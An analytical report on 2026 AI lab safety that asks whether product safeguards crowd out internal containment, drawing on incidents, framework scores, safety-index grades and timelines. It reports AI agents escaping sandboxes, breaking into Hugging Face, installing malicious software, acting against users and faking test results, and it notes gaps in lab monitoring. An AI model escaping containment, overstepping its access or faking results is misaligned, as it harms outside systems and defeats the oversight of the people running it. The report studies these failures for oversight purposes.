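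The other half of Cotra's argument is a forecast that containment will keep failing. It fits OpenAI's incident, in which agents defeated real barriers, better than Anthropic's, which Anthropic believes wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Defenders can also use more capable models to find security holes first, and a lab can refuse to run an agent that it can't contain. Verma (2026) objects to relying on containment for a different reason. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, she argues that labs tightened security quickly after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do.

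If Cotra is right, a lab that moved all its refusal staff to containment would still be in trouble, because the work in shortest supply would be fixing how models learn. Anthropic's experience suggests that this work competes with making models more capable. By spring 2026, Anthropic's push for capability had it producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems. Product refusals had no obvious part in the backlog.

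OpenAI may also have been warned that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mentions media reports of such a warning. If those reports are accurate, the explanations of neglect and a fault in training partly overlap.

### Staff doubts in November 2026

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

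A company that kept a model internal would no longer need most product safeguards, but the model could still be stolen and agents could still break out. These risks may grow if the company uses the model heavily for research. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

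"Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the staff who work with these models know more about them than outsiders do, and their doubts are about the controls that outsiders can't test. If the labs started holding back their best models, they would need to put more of their effort into containment to stay as safe as they are now.

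### How far a few severe cases can be generalised

The public sees an unrepresentative sample of incidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another of the outside investigators, argues that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm other people than incidents that stay inside the lab (cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), 2026). The known cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg". The United States has no federal requirement to report incidents with internal models.

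Some contained incidents become public. OpenAI disclosed that another powerful internal model had repeatedly escaped its sandbox, and that the company had paused the model, fixed the problem and turned it back on (The Next Web, *OpenAI's maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That makes bad luck at one or two companies an unlikely explanation, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing the total number of runs.

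Anthropic's first search found three incidents, involving six of about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. Although the rate was low, a single run put malicious software on 15 outside systems. Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure. A longer list of incidents may also just reflect a more thorough search.

The investigations also have limits. Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The three researchers had six days on site and no access to the research model that powered 95% of the agents. They relied heavily on AI models to read the records, and one of those models had taken part in the attack. The researchers' report is still much better than a company's own account alone, and OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

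One severe incident is enough to disprove a claim that a control worked everywhere. OpenAI's report shows that in July 2026 the company wasn't running its reasoning monitors on some of its most dangerous tests. This doesn't show what share of its staff or computing power OpenAI devoted to containment, because a large programme can miss one kind of workload, as Anthropic's did.

The incidents are even weaker evidence for crowding out. Anthropic's January incident happened five months before the export controls that put its product safeguards under heavy pressure, so that pressure can't have caused it. OpenAI's decision of June 27 would be more informative, but the company's report records the advice to continue without the reasons for it. Crowding out would be a reasonable explanation if the people who understood the danger were busy preparing safeguards for a launch, but not if they looked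 at the evidence and thought the run was harmless.

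## Comparing labs and following changes over time

A comparison across many labs might show whether product safeguards and internal security compete for resources, which incidents at one or two labs can't show. If product safeguards take effort away from internal security, the labs with the strongest product safeguards should tend to have weaker security. If both depend on a shared cause, such as cautious managers, the same labs should be strong at both.

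A positive correlation between labs' strength in product safeguards and in security doesn't rule out crowding out, because larger labs can be stronger in both. Suppose one lab has 200 safety staff, with 120 on product safeguards and 80 on security, while a smaller lab has 40, split 24 and 16. The larger lab is stronger in both areas, even if everyone who joins the product team in either lab comes from security. A clear negative correlation would be better evidence of crowding out, because it would have to appear despite the differences in size.

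### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria, another did it for governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

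The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing decisions. Protective measures make up half of the treatment score, which Stelling and colleagues divide into "containment" (35%), deployment measures (35%) and "assurance processes" (30%). Containment here means information security that stops people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out, so it corresponds to weight security. Deployment measures are product safeguards. Assurance processes are meant to guard against loss of control and are the study's closest equivalent to internal agent containment. Product safeguards and weight security each make up about 4% of a company's overall score.

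The table gives each company's scores, with its rank in brackets. Companies with the same score share the average of the ranks they cover.

| Company | Product safeguards | Weight security | Squared difference in rank | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25% (6) | 74% (1) | 25 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 40% (2) | 40% (3.5) | 2.25 | 14% |
| Cohere | 15% (10.5) | 19% (8) | 6.25 | 0% |
| G42 | 30% (4) | 34% (5) | 1 | 2% |
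| Google DeepMind | 40% (2) | 25% (7) | 25 | 22% |
| Magic | 15% (10.5) | 6% (10) | 0.25 | 5% |
| Meta | 25% (6) | 10% (9) | 9 | 8% |
| Microsoft | 25% (6) | 49% (2) | 16 | 5% |
| Naver | 10% (12) | 0% (11.5) | 0.25 | 0% |
| Nvidia | 19% (8.5) | 30% (6) | 6.25 | 7% |
| OpenAI | 40% (2) | 40% (3.5) | 2.25 | 30% |
| xAI | 19% (8.5) | 0% (11.5) | 9 | 0% |

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1, when the two rankings are exact opposites, to 1, when they are identical. The squared differences add up to 102.5, so for twelve companies it is:

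1 − (6 × 102.5) / (12 × (12² − 1)) ≈ 0.64

Companies that scored well on product safeguards also tended to score well on weight security. The correlation is 0.63 after correcting for ties, which lowers it slightly. If companies were simply substituting one for the other, the correlation would be negative. Product safeguards and loss of control are more strongly correlated, at 0.80.

With only twelve companies, the 0.63 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. Amazon and Google DeepMind, whose differences are in opposite directions, account for about half of the squared differences. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on the company's security infrastructure and names specific encryption standards, which is easy for a company with a huge cloud business.

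Some companies also write more thorough documents. The governance score is a rough measure of this thoroughness, because a company that carefully describes its committees and audits will probably describe everything else carefully too. Controlling for governance reduces the correlation between product safeguards and security from 0.63 to about 0.43, which could easily be chance with twelve companies.

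The result also depends on the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues separately scored whether companies specify how strong their protections must be. In these scores, the correlation between product safeguards and security is only 0.15. This is mainly due to OpenAI, which ranked first for its product thresholds but tied for last on security because it declined to state what level of security would be enough. Without OpenAI, the correlation rises to 0.49.

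For the five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the correlation is 0.92 for measures and −0.67 for thresholds. Quoted alone, each figure would seem to support a different side of the argument, but five companies are too few for either correlation to mean much.

All the scores describe documents, and what a company does may differ considerably. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Several of the frameworks are also out of date, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have published new versions. SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers worked, also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42's two ranks are very close, so leaving it out changes almost nothing.

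### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. Seven independent experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the export controls and the Hugging Face incident.

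No domain covers only one kind of safeguard. "Current Harms" is the closest match for product safeguards, because it includes four safety benchmarks and an indicator on whether customers can remove safeguards by further training. But it also includes privacy, watermarking and military use. "Existential Safety" includes internal monitoring and control, alongside company strategy, published research and support for outside researchers. The table compares these grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

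| Company | Current Harms, December 2025 | Current Harms, July 2026 | Existential Safety, December 2025 | Existential Safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C- | C | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | D | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D- | F | F |
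| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

The rank correlation between the two domains in July is 0.84, but six of the nine companies share an F for Existential Safety. Changes over time are a slightly better test, because a company's size and general caution don't usually change much in seven months. Anthropic and OpenAI improved in both domains, and no company rose in one while falling in the other. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud already had an F, so their grades couldn't have fallen even if their internal safety had declined. The institute also added two indicators to Current Harms and one expert to the panel between the editions.

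Product safeguards also count in both domains. The first example in the institute's list of constructive work on existential safety is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. This overlap makes a company's two grades more similar, regardless of what the company does internally.

The domain grade is a poor guide to containment, as Z.ai's F shows. The Chinese company told the institute that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses it for unexpected AI behaviour, and monitors and edits suspicious outputs live. That is more specific than Meta's plan, which is mostly a promise to assess and report on internal risks. But the researchers found no relevant safety papers by Z.ai, and the company has no public strategy for existential risk.

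### Do ratings reward what outsiders can see?

According to its list of limitations, the index has no indicator for spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A lab could therefore double or halve that spending without directly affecting its grade.

Internal monitoring has a small effect on a company's overall grade. If the experts weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, which they didn't have to do, it would make up one twenty-fourth of the grade, or about 4%. The four safety benchmarks together would make up about 7%, and the information-sharing domain about 17%. Improving internal monitoring from an F to an A would add about 0.17 points to a company's score, while the same improvement in information sharing would add 0.67.

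A company can also draw criticism by being open. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute now recommends that OpenAI assess internal risks before broad internal use begins. The recommendation is sensible, but other companies may have the same practice or a worse one and have avoided criticism by not disclosing it.

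Ratings of documents have a different bias, towards companies that write a lot down rather than towards refusals. Stelling and colleagues found more precise promises about security than about product safeguards, with a best score of 74% for security and 40% for product safeguards. They suggest that security teams can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity.

Tests of the models themselves can only cover the product side. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's ranking of four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one. Despite its name, the leaderboard doesn't cover the security of model weights.

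Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If so, a rating that can't measure the security of model weights gives a lab another reason to work on something else, as in the multitask model. A rating agency could reduce this effect by putting more emphasis on independent audits of internal controls, even if the results stayed confidential.

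### Did one side slow down when the other sped up?

Timing could show more than a comparison of grades, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough dates to try it.

| Period in 2026 | Company | Product side | Internal side |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early June | Anthropic | Doubled its cyber safeguards staff before launching Fable 5 | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy; postponed one security project to focus on another |
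| June 12–30 | Anthropic | Built a new classifier to get the export controls lifted | No published figures |
| June 26 to July 13 | OpenAI | Previewed and launched GPT-5.6 | Let a test continue after an alert; its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| August to September | OpenAI | Strengthened Astra's safeguards | Added isolation, monitoring and stronger rules for responding to alerts |
| August to October | Anthropic | Made its classifiers more precise and finished a jailbreak-finding system early | Resumed cyber tests with live monitoring; left part of a security project undone |

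In spring and again after the July incidents, both companies expanded their work on product refusals and internal security at the same time. To do so, Anthropic cut back on new product features and OpenAI cut back on model development. The two kinds of safety work don't appear to have competed for a fixed pool of people, although staff could have moved between them without the companies mentioning it.

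The best circumstantial evidence for crowding out is the timing of events at OpenAI in early summer. According to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted the model's abilities tested first. OpenAI released the preview on June 26. The next day, the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue despite the security alert. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9, and the agents began breaking into Hugging Face two days later.

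Executives and senior engineers busy with officials and a major launch might well have missed a warning about an internal test. But OpenAI also hadn't responded effectively to the first signs in late May, a month before the preview. And big labs release models so often that almost any incident will fall close to a launch. OpenAI could help settle the matter by disclosing what the people who handled the alert were working on that week.

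The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before it lifted the export controls on Anthropic, so both labs were under similar pressure for part of the same month. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports on both decisions. The overlap makes OpenAI a weaker comparison for testing how the controls affected Anthropic. Google and Meta would make better comparisons, but they don't publish month-by-month information about their internal security work.

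### Where safeguards compete and where they help each other

Product safeguards and internal security arguably compete because they need the same people. An experienced security engineer can work on account checks for customers or on isolation for research computers, but not on both at once. A team that has just learned how a model's cyber abilities work is useful for either kind of work. Anthropic's transfers show that at least some staff can switch quickly.

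They also show that a lab can take the people from other parts of the company, in this case mostly from ordinary product engineering. One safeguard crowds out another only if managers protect the rest of the company and make the safety teams share what is left. Some managers probably do this, but Anthropic did the opposite in April.

Management attention is harder to replace, so crowding out is most likely to happen there, if it happens at all. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, reports on both dangerous capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews such reports, but the company's leaders make the final decisions.

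Some safety work serves both products and internal security. Z.ai uses safeguards against cyber and biological misuse on its internal models as well as its products. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its safeguards for broad internal use depend partly on the classifier and the type of harm, which suggests that it uses at least some of its product classifiers internally. OpenAI uses similar monitoring systems for Astra's customers and its own coding agents.

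Reusing product safeguards helps least with tests of dangerous abilities, like those behind the summer's incidents, because labs run these tests with the blocking classifiers off. Product teams also have less reason to build the protections these tests need, such as network isolation.

### Other explanations for weak internal controls

Competition between companies could reduce all kinds of safety work at once. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, in some cases by making those promises depend on what competitors do. Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

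Promises about products weakened too. In 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and Google DeepMind became vaguer about how it would monitor models after release. Labs would have had little reason to weaken these promises if they were simply moving effort to visible product measures. But product safeguards improved over roughly the same period, at least at Anthropic, where newer classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests and used much less computing power. A likely reason is that competition puts the least pressure on safeguards that let a company launch sooner and the most on promises that could delay a launch, which is mainly where strict internal security falls.

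If researchers' dislike of inconvenience affects which internal controls labs adopt, the controls that slow people down should lag behind the rest. If only visibility mattered, labs should neglect all internal controls about equally, since outsiders can't test any of them. The first pattern fits the evidence better. Anthropic's own goals include central logs of AI development, which hardly interrupt anyone, but it recommends stricter measures, such as dividing up internal access and restricting who can modify models, only for the industry as a whole. It also narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude some of its own insiders.

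OpenAI ran some of its most dangerous cyber tests without reasoning monitors. Inattention is a better explanation than inconvenience, since these monitors barely slow a test. It's unclear whether managers were focused on product safeguards, research or something else.

Laws and officials have also concentrated on model release. Both US interventions in June restricted who could use a model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the proposed MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach. A lab that is willing to do only so much to comply with rules will deal with those on release first. This could leave internal controls weak even if product safeguards took no resources from them, as with the lab in the staffing example that can hire freely but gets little credit for internal work.

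These explanations can all be true at once. Inconvenience and the lack of outside demand explain most of the known gaps without assuming that labs moved staff or computing power from one safeguard to another. Crowding out helps explain the gaps mainly where the same few executives have to decide about both kinds of safeguard.

### How the four predictions have done

The prediction that a sudden demand for product safeguards would slow internal security remains mostly untested. The timing of OpenAI's missed alert fits the prediction, but Anthropic's large security effort shortly before the launch of Fable 5 doesn't. Neither company publishes enough about its internal deadlines to show a delay of a few weeks.

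It is also too early to say whether labs with separate security budgets have shorter delays, because no lab publishes such a budget. Of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and the job includes overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic has also published its missed security deadlines, while most companies haven't published any security deadlines. Counting known delays would therefore make Anthropic look the worst, even though its arrangements are the clearest.

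The evidence is better for the idea that labs mainly guard against their own losses. Ten of the twelve companies scored higher on weight security than on loss of control, and the other two scored zero on both. The median score was about 27% for weight security and 6% for loss of control. Meta, which has given away the weights of many of its models, scored only 10% on security measures. But ordinary cybersecurity has had decades to develop and methods for controlling AI agents are new, so the same gap could appear at a lab that cared equally about both.

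The last prediction was that labs would work harder on an internal control once someone with power over them started to inspect it, and that new policies would come before better test results. This has held up quite well so far. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in California and the EU. In April 2026, Google DeepMind extended its coverage of internal deployment, and Meta promised to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the authorities where appropriate. These are only policies. Meta's new version also replaced an instruction to stop development at the highest risk level with one to continue with safeguards.

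The July incidents then drew attention to internal controls, which had rarely received much. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action, and OpenAI made its biggest improvements to its internal controls in the following weeks. A stronger test will come after December 31, the deadline the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. If the auditors examine internal systems as well as released models, work on containment and weight security should speed up in early 2027, and any lab with a fixed safety budget should start to fall behind on its product safeguards.
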